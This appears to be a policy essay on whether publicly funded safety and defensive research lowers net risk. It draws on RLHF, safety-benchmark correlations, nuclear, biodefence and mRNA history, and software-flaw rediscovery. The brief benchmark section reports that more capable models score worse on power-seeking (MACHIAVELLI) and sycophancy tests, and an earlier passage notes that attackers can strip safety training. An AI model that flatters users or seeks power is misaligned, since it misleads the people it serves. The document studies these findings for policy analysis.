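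The link between safety research and more capable AI became much clearer when OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a project of OpenAI's alignment team, compared a model trained with RLHF to GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger and had not been trained this way. People preferred the smaller model's answers. It had less knowledge than GPT-3 but was better at doing what users asked, which is also what customers pay for. OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT later that year, and by one estimate the chatbot had 100 million monthly users within two months.

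*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that all the leading labs now use RLHF and that attackers can remove the resulting safety training fairly easily. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that companies would want RLHF even if they did not care about catastrophic risk, because it makes models more helpful and less likely to insult customers. The method is also expected to fail for AI that is far more capable than people, since people could no longer judge its answers. RLHF therefore brought commercial benefits early but may protect least against the most dangerous systems.

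People disagree about how much RLHF accelerated AI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that other training methods worked almost as well, that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway, and that safety researchers contribute only a small part of total progress. His 2017 paper supports the second point, since it credits a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings. A critic replied in the comments that RLHF was the main reason for ChatGPT's success, and estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

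The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2 to 5 per cent. Another participant estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic thought the money would have a larger effect because more of it would go directly towards building advanced AI. These are guesses by people with a stake in the argument, and the ChatGPT estimate concerns the product's release, not RLHF alone.

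If somebody would have invented RLHF anyway, the early research deserves less blame for speeding up capabilities, but also less credit for improving safety. Christiano's side reasonably answers that doing useful work sooner still matters, but so does causing harm sooner. If a grant brings such a method forward by two years, it brings forward both the products that use it and the alignment research that depends on it.

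Private companies paid for this work, so it is evidence about safety research in general, not about public grants. But a university could have published the same method, and companies would have had the same reasons to adopt it.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

A government that funds safety research needs some way to tell whether it is getting safety or just more capable AI. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tests whether common safety benchmarks can distinguish the two. The title refers to presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety.

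They first measured the general capability of 26 chat models using benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the combination of these scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation, and each model's value on it served as its capability score. To check whether models with higher capability scores also did better on safety benchmarks, they used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the two rankings are identical, zero means that they are unrelated, and −100 per cent means that one is the reverse of the other.

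| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
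| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other. The first four safety benchmarks in the table therefore tracked general capability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests did. The two bias benchmarks were mostly independent of general capability, and more capable models tended to behave worse on the last two benchmarks.

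The choice of formula can affect how closely a measure of calibration tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy, because it also improves when a model is right more often. A measure that isolates the error in the model's confidence had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent. If a funder paid for better Brier scores, a lab could deliver them by training a larger model that was no better calibrated.

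These correlations show that capability research can raise safety scores without any separate work on safety, but not that safety research speeds up capabilities. A funder who relies on such scores may therefore fund capability research by mistake. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark measures anything important.

The models in the study are now old, but later work also finds that the relationship varies. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) concludes that safety and capability in AI agents are only partly correlated, and that safety-specific training reduced vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would predict.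 This is encouraging for funders because it suggests that their money can improve safety separately from capability.

The answer also depends on what counts as safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that GPT-5 might rate as less safe than GPT-2, which was too weak to help anyone design a weapon. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes but still be more useful to a terrorist.

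Better benchmarks would help only if people used them. The benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) often did not know whether anyone used theirs, and some doubted that safety benchmarks were meaningful at all.

### Defensive and civilian research

Defensive research creates a similar problem when it relies on a skill that attackers also want, such as finding software flaws. One AI system in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. Bengio and colleagues warn that developing AI to defend against AI-enabled threats may also speed up attacks, sometimes in unpredictable ways.

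Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) write in a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report, *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, that many, if not most, peaceful AI applications could be put to harmful use. They distinguish deliberate misuse from accidents and from structural risks, in which AI changes society in harmful ways that nobody intended. Civilian AI could, for example, intensify competition between military powers even if no one stole or misused it, and a public programme could not prevent that by screening every user.

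Small and medium-sized companies told the SIPRI researchers that dual use was rarely a top priority and that they were less able to deal with it than the largest AI companies. Governments often support small companies because they lack money, so this finding matters for public funding. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that AI developers will not manage these risks adequately by themselves, and they want governments to pay for independent testing and help small companies assess their work. Their research drew on more than 200 experts, but it identifies possible dangers and does not measure how often publicly funded research has contributed to harm. The phrase "most applications" also does not mean that most grants are dangerous, because a harmful use may be possible without being likely.

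### How far funders can limit spillover

Supporters of public investment can answer that spillover varies by topic, so funders should choose topics carefully. This answer has the best evidence. Ren and colleagues studied safety benchmarks whose overlap with capability ranged from almost complete to none, and in the study of biological tools, most of the best ones were judged not to have high potential for misuse. Ren and colleagues also found that intuition was a poor guide to which benchmarks would overlap, and recommended that developers report each benchmark's correlation with capability. A funder could make that a condition of a grant. But this check covers only the benchmark score, not the other effects of the method used to improve it. For example, a technique that makes a chatbot less sycophantic could also make it more popular and bring in money for the next model.

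Funders can also publish protective results while restricting the parts that would help an attacker. Horvitz's team showed that people from several organisations can keep a weakness secret long enough to repair it. Google DeepMind gives only selected researchers access to AlphaProteo, which designs new proteins. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a January 2026 proposal from the biosecurity programme of NTI, a US non-profit, to set access to each biological tool according to its level of risk. These cases show that selective release is feasible, but they don't show how much misuse it prevents.

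Publicly funded scientists usually publish their work, but once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. Some protection may survive open release if developers remove dangerous material from the data before training. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this was ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added after training, though it may also remove useful knowledge.

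Some new capabilities may also help defenders more than attackers. For example, DARPA is funding a project called TRACTOR to translate old C programs into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. Such a translator can help owners make their programs safer, but it is much less useful to attackers who cannot change those programs. Google also reports that Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding software flaws, has stopped attackers from exploiting one.

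There is less evidence that such advantages are common. One biosecurity study that Bengio and colleagues cite suggests that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. They consider the balance in computer security uncertain, partly because defenders need more reliable tools than attackers do. An attacker can try a tool that fails nine times out of ten, but a hospital cannot install software fixes that might shut down its systems.

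## What civilian nuclear, biodefence and weapons-scientist programmes did to risk

Governments funded peaceful and protective work in dangerous fields long before modern AI. Four of these efforts left enough evidence to ask whether the funding lowered net risk: civilian nuclear aid, grants to former Soviet weapons scientists, American biodefence, and mRNA vaccines.

### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 the US president, Dwight Eisenhower, proposed that countries with nuclear technology share it for peaceful purposes. The policy, known as Atoms for Peace, offered help with energy, medicine and research on condition that recipients did not use the technology for weapons. Hymans (2011) recounts that the idea later became part of the founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and of Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The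 policy never had a single budget. The United States offered friendly countries half the cost of a research reactor, up to $350,000, and other suppliers ran their own programmes.

The danger was obvious from the start because civilian and military nuclear work share much of their technology. A power reactor produces plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate for new fuel or a bomb. An enrichment plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for weapons.

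Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether peaceful nuclear help led to weapons, using more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. This was true even of help that looked innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. One case study is India, whose first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

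Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's Technical Cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear help. They found that countries were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they received aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing and is the part of civilian nuclear work that overlaps most with bomb-making.

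In both findings, cause may run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) reports that Sweden planned its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a weapons programme. A statistical study can easily mistake a case like this, where an interest in weapons leads to civilian work, for one where civilian work leads to an interest in weapons.

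Miller reaches a much more reassuring conclusion. He compared how likely countries with and without nuclear power were to start a weapons programme in a given year from 1954 to 2000. The chance was 0.17 per cent for countries with an operating power reactor and 0.25 per cent for those without. If reactors under construction also count, the order reverses, to 0.51 per cent with nuclear power and 0.20 per cent without. All these figures rest on very few events. The 0.51 per cent represents four new weapons programmes in 780 country-years, and one of the four was in Iran, where the reactor project was dormant when weapons work began.

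Countries with nuclear power tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build. Once Miller adjusted for this, having a reactor in operation or under construction raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 40 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of his nine main models, the estimated effect of nuclear power was negative but not clearly different from zero.

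Nuclear power also did not clearly help countries finish a bomb. Of the nine countries that sought weapons while they had a nuclear energy programme, four succeeded, compared with three of the eight that had none. This small gap in success rates widens to 50 per cent against about 29 per cent if North Korea is classified as having an energy programme.

With so few cases, a study like this could miss a real effect, as Miller acknowledges. Miller also counted only power reactors, leaving out research reactors, whereas Fuhrmann counted agreements of many kinds. Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria all sought weapons without an energy programme, so in Miller's comparison they are evidence that countries don't need one. But all five signed agreements related to nuclear power at some point, and if they signed before they sought weapons, they support Fuhrmann. Civilian help may therefore spread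 useful knowledge, and building power reactors may add little further danger.

Miller argues that the link is weak because nuclear power makes a country easier to watch and to punish. In the declassified American intelligence assessments he examined, analysts underestimated weapons programmes 51.5 per cent of the time when the country had no energy programme, but only 14.8 per cent of the time when it had one. They were not much more accurate about countries with energy programmes, however, because they overestimated those countries' weapons programmes far more often. The United States also imposed sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which a country with an energy programme was seeking weapons, compared with 8.9 per cent for countries without one.

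Sanctions hurt more when a country depends on imported fuel. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American pressure over their nuclear work, most said Taiwan had to give in because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden's dependence on American technology also helped dissuade it from using its civilian reactors for weapons. Hymans goes further and argues that civilian cooperation may often have hampered developing countries' capacity to build nuclear weapons.

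Supplier countries created these restraints because they feared that nuclear energy would spread the bomb. From 1978, the United States exported nuclear technology only to countries that accepted inspections at all their nuclear sites. France had acquired the bomb before the United States developed a strong policy against proliferation, and it used the same reactors to make electricity and weapons plutonium. Miller suggests that the old prediction of a nuclear-armed world may have been partly a "self-defeating prophecy". If he is right, inspections and sanctions are much of the reason that fewer countries than predicted got the bomb, and a government that copied the peaceful aid without the limits should not expect the same result.

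### Grants to former Soviet weapons scientists

The collapse of the Soviet Union led to the closest historical test of using public money to draw talent away from dangerous work. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*. Western governments feared that unpaid weapons experts would sell their skills abroad. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that a former director of a Soviet biological weapons institute, desperate for work, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992.

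The United States and its partners responded with research grants. Science centres in Moscow and Kiev paid scientists and engineers for research so that they would not sell their knowledge (Congressional Research Service, 2005). The US Department of Energy ran a separate programme to move weapons scientists into commercial work and had spent about $309 million on it by 2007.

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed more than 600 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes. About a fifth said they would consider working in a "rogue" state (Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea). The figure was 12 per cent among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25 per cent among those who had not. Ball said at the Wilson Center that the results showed "the programs work".

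That is a large difference, but the grants may not have caused all of it. Scientists who already preferred to work with the West were probably more likely to apply. A fairer comparison would be between the winners and the 12 per cent of respondents who had applied and been refused, but the 25 per cent figure combines these people with others who had never applied. The survey also recorded what people said they would consider, and very few of them would ever have received an offer. Russia's atomic energy ministry kept the survey team out of its institutes, so the sample excluded many of the nuclear specialists whom Western governments worried about most. The science centre programme paid for the survey, which was evaluating the programme's own grants.

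Better evidence that grants can change careers comes from a privately funded programme. Shortly after the Soviet Union broke up, the financier George Soros paid for grants of about $500 each to more than 28,000 scientists. Eligibility depended on a formula based on past publications, so Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, could compare scientists who narrowly qualified with those who narrowly missed out, much as Howell did with companies seeking energy grants. The grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cut-off, made them more likely to stay in science, and had lasting effects.

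This design is much stronger than a survey, but it doesn't measure whether grants kept scientists from building weapons for other countries. Soros was trying to save Soviet science in general, and many of the scientists who left it went into business or other ordinary jobs. A grant that kept a physicist in a Moscow laboratory when he would otherwise have opened a shop did not divert him from building a bomb for Iran. The study does show that a small grant can keep people in research when they have almost nothing else, which had to be true for the weapons-scientist programmes to work.

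Many of the recipients may not have been weapons scientists. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 97 of the Energy Department's projects. More than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists involved did not claim any experience with weapons of mass destruction, and some were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons.

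Combining the two sources gives a rough estimate of how much this reduces the benefit. Suppose the grants caused the whole 13-point difference in Ball and Gerber's survey, so that 100 grants left 13 fewer scientists willing to work for a rogue state. In the survey, people with weapons experience were as willing to go as others. If only 45 of the 100 recipients had such experience, about six of the 13 would be people whose departure posed a serious danger. That may still be well worth the cost of the grants, since a single expert could save a weapons programme years of work, but it is less than half the benefit implied by the 13-point difference.

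Officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes GAO interviewed also said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. Some of the institutes still did weapons work, so public money meant to shrink a pool of dangerous expertise could have helped to renew it.

Knowledge can spread abroad even when scientists stay at home. Parrish and Robinson (2000) point to "brain drain through training", in which foreign students come to learn from the experts. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) discusses a later allegation that a veteran of a leading Soviet weapons institute had helped Iran's nuclear programme. He denies the allegation.

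Nobody knows how many experts would have gone to work for hostile governments without the grants. Issues in Science and Technology reported that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that developed biological weapons under civilian cover, had left the former Soviet Union, but no one knew how many had moved to countries of concern. The programmes probably reduced the risk somewhat, because they were cheap and reached people with strong reasons to leave. Leading AI researchers are in almost the opposite position, because wealthy companies compete to hire them.

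### US biodefence after 2001

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The federal government responded by greatly expanding biodefence, which aims to detect biological attacks and to develop vaccines and drugs against them. Biodefence research funding at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from about $50 million in 2001 to more than $1.5 billion a year within a few years.

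Many microbiologists thought this was hurting public health. In March 2005 more than 750 of them, led by Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, sent an open letter to the head of the NIH. They had counted grants from its infectious disease institute before and after the expansion:

| Subject of the grant | 1996 to 2000 | 2001 to January 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria seen as likely weapons, such as anthrax and plague | 33 | 497 |
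| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 |
| Harmless microbes used to study basic biology | 490 | 289 |

The signatories concluded that the agency had diverted money from diseases that kill many people to diseases that hardly anyone catches. The heads of the NIH and its infectious disease institute replied that the biodefence money was extra funding from Congress that would not otherwise have gone to microbiology. If so, the agency took no money from other research, but public spending can still crowd out work in one subject if researchers leave it for another where most of the new grants are. The counts exaggerate the decline a little because the later period was several months shorter. They also measure research effort rather than disease, so they cannot show how many people were worse off.

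A more serious charge against biodefence is that one of its own scientists sent the anthrax letters, the deadliest biological attack in American history. In 2008 the FBI identified the sender as Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, and in 2010 it closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

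The FBI's case rested partly on rare mutations in the anthrax from the letters, which investigators matched to a flask that Ivins controlled. *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* (National Academies, 2011) found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, and that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The FBI answered that it had never relied on science alone and had also drawn on Ivins's late nights in the laboratory, his emails and his conduct during the investigation. The review leaves room for doubt about Ivins but does not implicate anyone else.

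The attack came before the funding boom, so the boom cannot have caused it. But it suggests that danger grows with the number of people who handle dangerous material. If each person with access had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of carrying out an attack, the yearly risk would be about 1 per cent with 1,000 people and almost 10 per cent with 10,000. The true chance per person is unknown and may be far lower. Congress also tightened the rules at about the time it raised the budget, and required background checks for people who work with the most dangerous microbes.

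Accidents in defensive work also increased the risk. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had for years been sending scores of laboratories live anthrax spores that its staff believed they had killed. Nobody is known to have developed anthrax as a result.

American biodefence also produced vaccines. The government bought enough smallpox vaccine for every American and paid for the development of Jynneos, a safer version for people with weak immune systems. No one has attacked the United States with smallpox, so the stockpile has not been used for its intended purpose. But when mpox, a related virus, spread through many countries in 2022, health services used Jynneos against it. *Vaccine Effectiveness of JYNNEOS against Mpox Disease in the United States* (Deputy and colleagues, 2023) estimated that two doses cut the risk of disease by about 66 per cent. The clearest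 measured benefit of this part of American biodefence was therefore protection during a natural outbreak.

### Public money behind mRNA vaccines

An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells genetic instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. Lalani and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, traced at least $31.9 billion of US public money invested in the Covid-19 versions. Only $337 million came before the pandemic. Of the rest, about $29 billion bought doses and some $2 billion paid for clinical trials.

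Roughly two thirds of the money spent before the pandemic came from the Defense Department and a federal agency set up to prepare for biological attacks and other health emergencies, so the vaccines were partly a result of biodefence. Unlike much anthrax research, this work gave an attacker little help, because it produced a method for delivering instructions to human cells, not for growing or spreading a pathogen.

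The vaccines worked. In the main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which had more than 43,000 participants, 162 people who received a placebo fell ill with Covid-19, compared with 8 who received the vaccine. Because the trial assigned the injections at random, the vaccine was the only plausible explanation for a gap that large.

Estimates of how many deaths COVID-19 vaccination prevented vary widely. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimates 19.8 million in the first year alone. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024* (Ioannidis et al., 2025) estimates about 2.5 million over almost four years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million.

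Watson's team built a model of how the virus spread in 185 countries and territories, fitted it to the number of deaths above normal, and then ran it again without vaccines. In the second run, many more people caught the virus, most of them before they had any immunity. Ioannidis's team made a simpler calculation, multiplying estimates of how many people had been infected by the chance that an infection would kill someone of a given age, and then by the share of those deaths that vaccination would prevent. They used lower fatality rates and did not count deaths that vaccines prevented by slowing the spread.

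That omission accounts for only part of the gap, because Watson's team attributed only about 4.3 million of their 19.8 million averted deaths to slower spread and less overcrowding in hospitals. The other 15.5 million came from direct protection. Most of the gap must come from other assumptions, especially how deadly the virus was and how many people would have caught it. Watson's model also assumed that people would have behaved the same without vaccines. If they had instead stayed at home more as deaths rose, fewer would have died, and the vaccines would have saved fewer lives than the model estimated.

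Both estimates cover all Covid-19 vaccines, including many that did not use mRNA, so dividing American spending by either number would not give the cost per death prevented by mRNA vaccines. But the investment looks good even on pessimistic assumptions. If mRNA vaccines accounted for only a tenth of the lower estimate, they prevented about 250,000 deaths, at a cost of under $130,000 each.

It is harder to establish what the public money added. Pfizer took no American money to develop its vaccine, though its partner BioNTech received a German government grant and the United States agreed in advance to buy 100 million doses for almost $2 billion. Companies had strong reasons to make a Covid-19 vaccine once the pandemic began, and some would have done so without government help. Public funding probably did more to speed up development and expand manufacturing than to make the invention possible,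 but getting vaccines even a few months sooner matters a great deal when a pandemic is killing thousands of people a day.

### Why protection against an adversary is harder to demonstrate

The Pfizer trial could produce a result within a few months because the virus was infecting people everywhere. No one can run a similar trial for anthrax attacks, because they are too rare and it would be unethical to expose volunteers to a disease that often kills. A special rule therefore lets American regulators approve a drug for such cases if it works in animals and appears safe in people. They used it in 2012 to approve raxibacumab, an anthrax treatment developed partly with biodefence money. Rabbits and monkeys that received the drug survived much more often, but how well it would work in a city after an attack can only be inferred.

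An adversary can also respond to a defence by switching weapons. Suppose a terrorist group has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding with anthrax and a 40 per cent chance with plague, so it prefers anthrax. A new vaccine then cuts the chance of success with anthrax to 5 per cent, and researchers running a trial would correctly find it 90 per cent effective. But the group switches to plague, and its chance of success falls only from 50 to 40 per cent. An evaluator would need to know the group's other options to measure the vaccine's effect on net risk, and the group has strong reason to hide them.

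Natural viruses also adapt, but they do not study defences in secret and wait for the best moment. When the Omicron variant of the coronavirus began infecting many vaccinated people in late 2021, doctors could see this happening, measure how much protection remained and update the vaccine.

Deterrence makes the effect of a defence even harder to measure. If a defence persuades a would-be attacker to give up, the result looks the same as a year in which nobody was planning an attack. The same problem arises when defensive AI work in biology, including Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, is judged by whether an attack occurs. Tests against simulated attackers are a partial substitute, as long as the testers are free to change their methods after seeing the defence.

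Defences against adversaries may still work, but a funder will usually have to accept weaker evidence for them. It can improve that evidence by choosing defences that also work against natural threats. Better ventilation, quick diagnostics and flexible vaccine factories, for example, would be tested regularly in ordinary outbreaks.

### What separated the better results from the worse

The mRNA vaccines did best because they directly reduced the harm, reached billions of people, and required little research that could help an attacker. Scientists at Moderna designed their vaccine from the virus's published genetic sequence, without a sample of the virus. Much of the anthrax research needed the pathogen itself, so more research gave more laboratories and people access to the pathogen. A funder can reduce this problem by choosing protective work that does not need the dangerous material, or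 by limiting who may handle it.

The nuclear record suggests that the conditions on aid matter as much as the aid. Help with civilian reactors gave recipients useful skills, but it also put inspectors on site and gave suppliers control over fuel. Public AI grants seldom carry similar conditions. A government that gives a company computing power or research money could require access for inspectors and withdraw the support if the company broke the terms. This would work only on companies that needed the support, and a frontier lab with billions of its own needs it much less than Taiwan needed uranium.

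The grants to Soviet scientists were cheap, and the scientists were eager to take them. The grants were weakest where officials counted the people they supported instead of checking what those people knew. A programme that pays AI researchers to move into safety would have the same problem if it reported how many people it had hired without checking how many had come from dangerous work.

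## Whether defensive spending has made software safer

Attacks on computers happen every day, and engineers can test a repair by trying the old attack again. The results of defence are therefore easier to count in software than in biology, although the number of repairs is still a poor measure of risk.

When a defender finds a flaw, risk falls only if attackers would otherwise have found it, someone fixes it, and computer owners install the fix in time. The fix can also help attackers, who can compare the program's old and new versions to identify the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated.

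Suppose defenders repair 100 flaws, 20 of which attackers would have found anyway, and half of all computers receive the repairs. Those computers are protected from the 20 threats. The other half remain exposed to them, and attackers can learn about the remaining 80 flaws by studying the repairs. If attackers use 8 of the 80, the repairs have removed 20 threats from half the computers and added 8 to the other half, a clear gain. If attackers use more than 20, the repairs have done more harm than good.

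In general, repairing a flaw reduces the number of exposed computers if

u × a > (1 − u) × (1 − a) × w

Here u is the share of computers that receive the repair in time, a is the chance that attackers would have found the flaw anyway, and w is the chance that they exploit a flaw they learned about only from the repair. The formula counts all computers equally, although some matter far more than others. But it shows why the value of a bug-finding programme depends on a, which researchers have tried to measure.

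### How often two people find the same flaw

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. For RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 zero-days that a private group that finds and exploits flaws had collected between 2002 and 2016. The flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years before becoming public. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months and a quarter more than nine and a half years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017).

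Other people rarely found the same flaws soon. RAND's figure was 5.7 per cent within a year. At that rate, if half of all computers update, a repair does more good than harm only if attackers exploit fewer than about 6 per cent of the flaws that repairs reveal to them. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* similarly concludes that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, US officials deciding in good faith whether to report a flaw or keep it for spying would seldom report it.

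The security researcher Bruce Schneier and two colleagues found much higher rediscovery rates in a study of more than 4,300 flaws. Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) summarises the study. The RAND figures in the table come from CyberScoop.

| Flaws studied | Time since first discovery | Share that someone else also found |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's collection | 1 year | 5.7% |
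| RAND's collection | 14 years | 40% |
| Schneier's full data | 1 year | 15 to 20% |
| Android only | 60 days | 13.9% |
| Android only | 90 days | 20% |
| Chrome only | 60 days | 12.6% |

The two studies probably differ because they looked at different flaws. RAND's came from people who wanted secret flaws that would last, while Schneier's came from widely used software that many people search for flaws, often for a reward. RAND could also count only rediscoveries that became public, so it missed cases where a second group of attackers found a flaw and kept quiet. Brown, of the security company Exodus, thought RAND's flaws were unusually durable, and told Motherboard (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*) that the average flaw lasts about one year and none lasts more than three.

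At a rate of 20 per cent, repairs are worthwhile even if attackers exploit almost a quarter of the flaws they learn about that way. Public money therefore probably prevents more attacks per flaw found when it pays for testing popular software than obscure software. Both studies predate modern AI. Attackers and defenders can now run similar models on the same code, which should make them more likely to find the same flaws.

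### Preventing flaws and finding them automatically

The clearest drop in software flaws came from changing how programmers write new code. A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write the wrong part of a computer's memory, and attackers can often use this to run their own code. The older languages C and C++ rely on programmers to avoid these mistakes, while Rust's compiler rejects most code that contains them.

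Google began writing more of Android's new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. It reported that memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, and that their share of all Android flaws fell from 76 to 24 per cent. These figures imply that the total fell from about 290 to at most a little over 200, so any increase in other kinds of flaws was smaller than the drop in memory-safety flaws.

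Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code. Flaws are concentrated in new or recently changed code, because people have already found many of the flaws in older code. Preventing a flaw also avoids the need to repair it and leaves attackers nothing to study. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison of one company's product, so other improvements may have contributed to the fall. But the fall is large, and the choice of programming language explains why it was concentrated in one type of flaw.

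This was mainly a private success. Google paid for the work on Android, and Rust was developed at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and is owned by a non-profit. DARPA's TRACTOR project would extend the benefit to old C programs that no company has a commercial reason to rewrite.

Google also pays for OSS-Fuzz, a free service that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Google launched it in 2016, two years after the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library. By May 2025, Google credited OSS-Fuzz with helping to find and fix more than 13,000 security flaws in 1,000 projects. If attackers would otherwise have found between 5.7 and 20 per cent of those flaws within a year, the service helped fix roughly 700 to 2,600 flaws before attackers found them, which would still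 be a substantial benefit.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge offers better evidence about public money. In the August 2025 final, AI systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours trying to find and repair flaws in real open-source C and Java programs without human help. The organisers planted flaws in the programs so that they would know what the systems had missed (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). The scoring favoured repair, the step that protects users, with up to six points for a working repair and up to two for proof that a flaw existed.

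Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 per cent. Some accounts say the systems found 77 per cent because DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The software's own developers found and repaired one of these at about the same time, a small example of rediscovery. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 repairs the teams supplied for real flaws were for Java programs. The teams supplied none for the six real flaws in C programs, even though memory-safety flaws are most common in C.

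DARPA's widely quoted figure of $152 is the cost per task, and repairs were only one kind of task. A task could also be proof of a flaw, a correct judgement about a bug report, or a set of linked findings. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models in the final, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 repairs (43 for planted flaws and 11 for real ones). A single system might spend less per repair, because several teams often worked on the same flaw. But the $6,600 leaves out salaries and the $29.5 million in prizes that DARPA (2024) announced for the whole competition.

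Zhang and colleagues tested how much the elaborate systems added. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, and two simple AI agents repaired 31 and 33. These tests were easier than the competition, because the researchers pointed the fuzzer at the right parts of each program and gave the agents an input that triggered the flaw. Still, the results suggest that finding or repairing about half the planted flaws did not require new technology. Several of the researchers are from Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but their finding makes the competition look less impressive.

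Reliability mattered as much as skill. The systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic methods would have finished in the top three. They also found that some repairs passed every automatic check but were wrong when people examined them. A programme that counts repairs without human review may therefore include some that leave the flaw unfixed.

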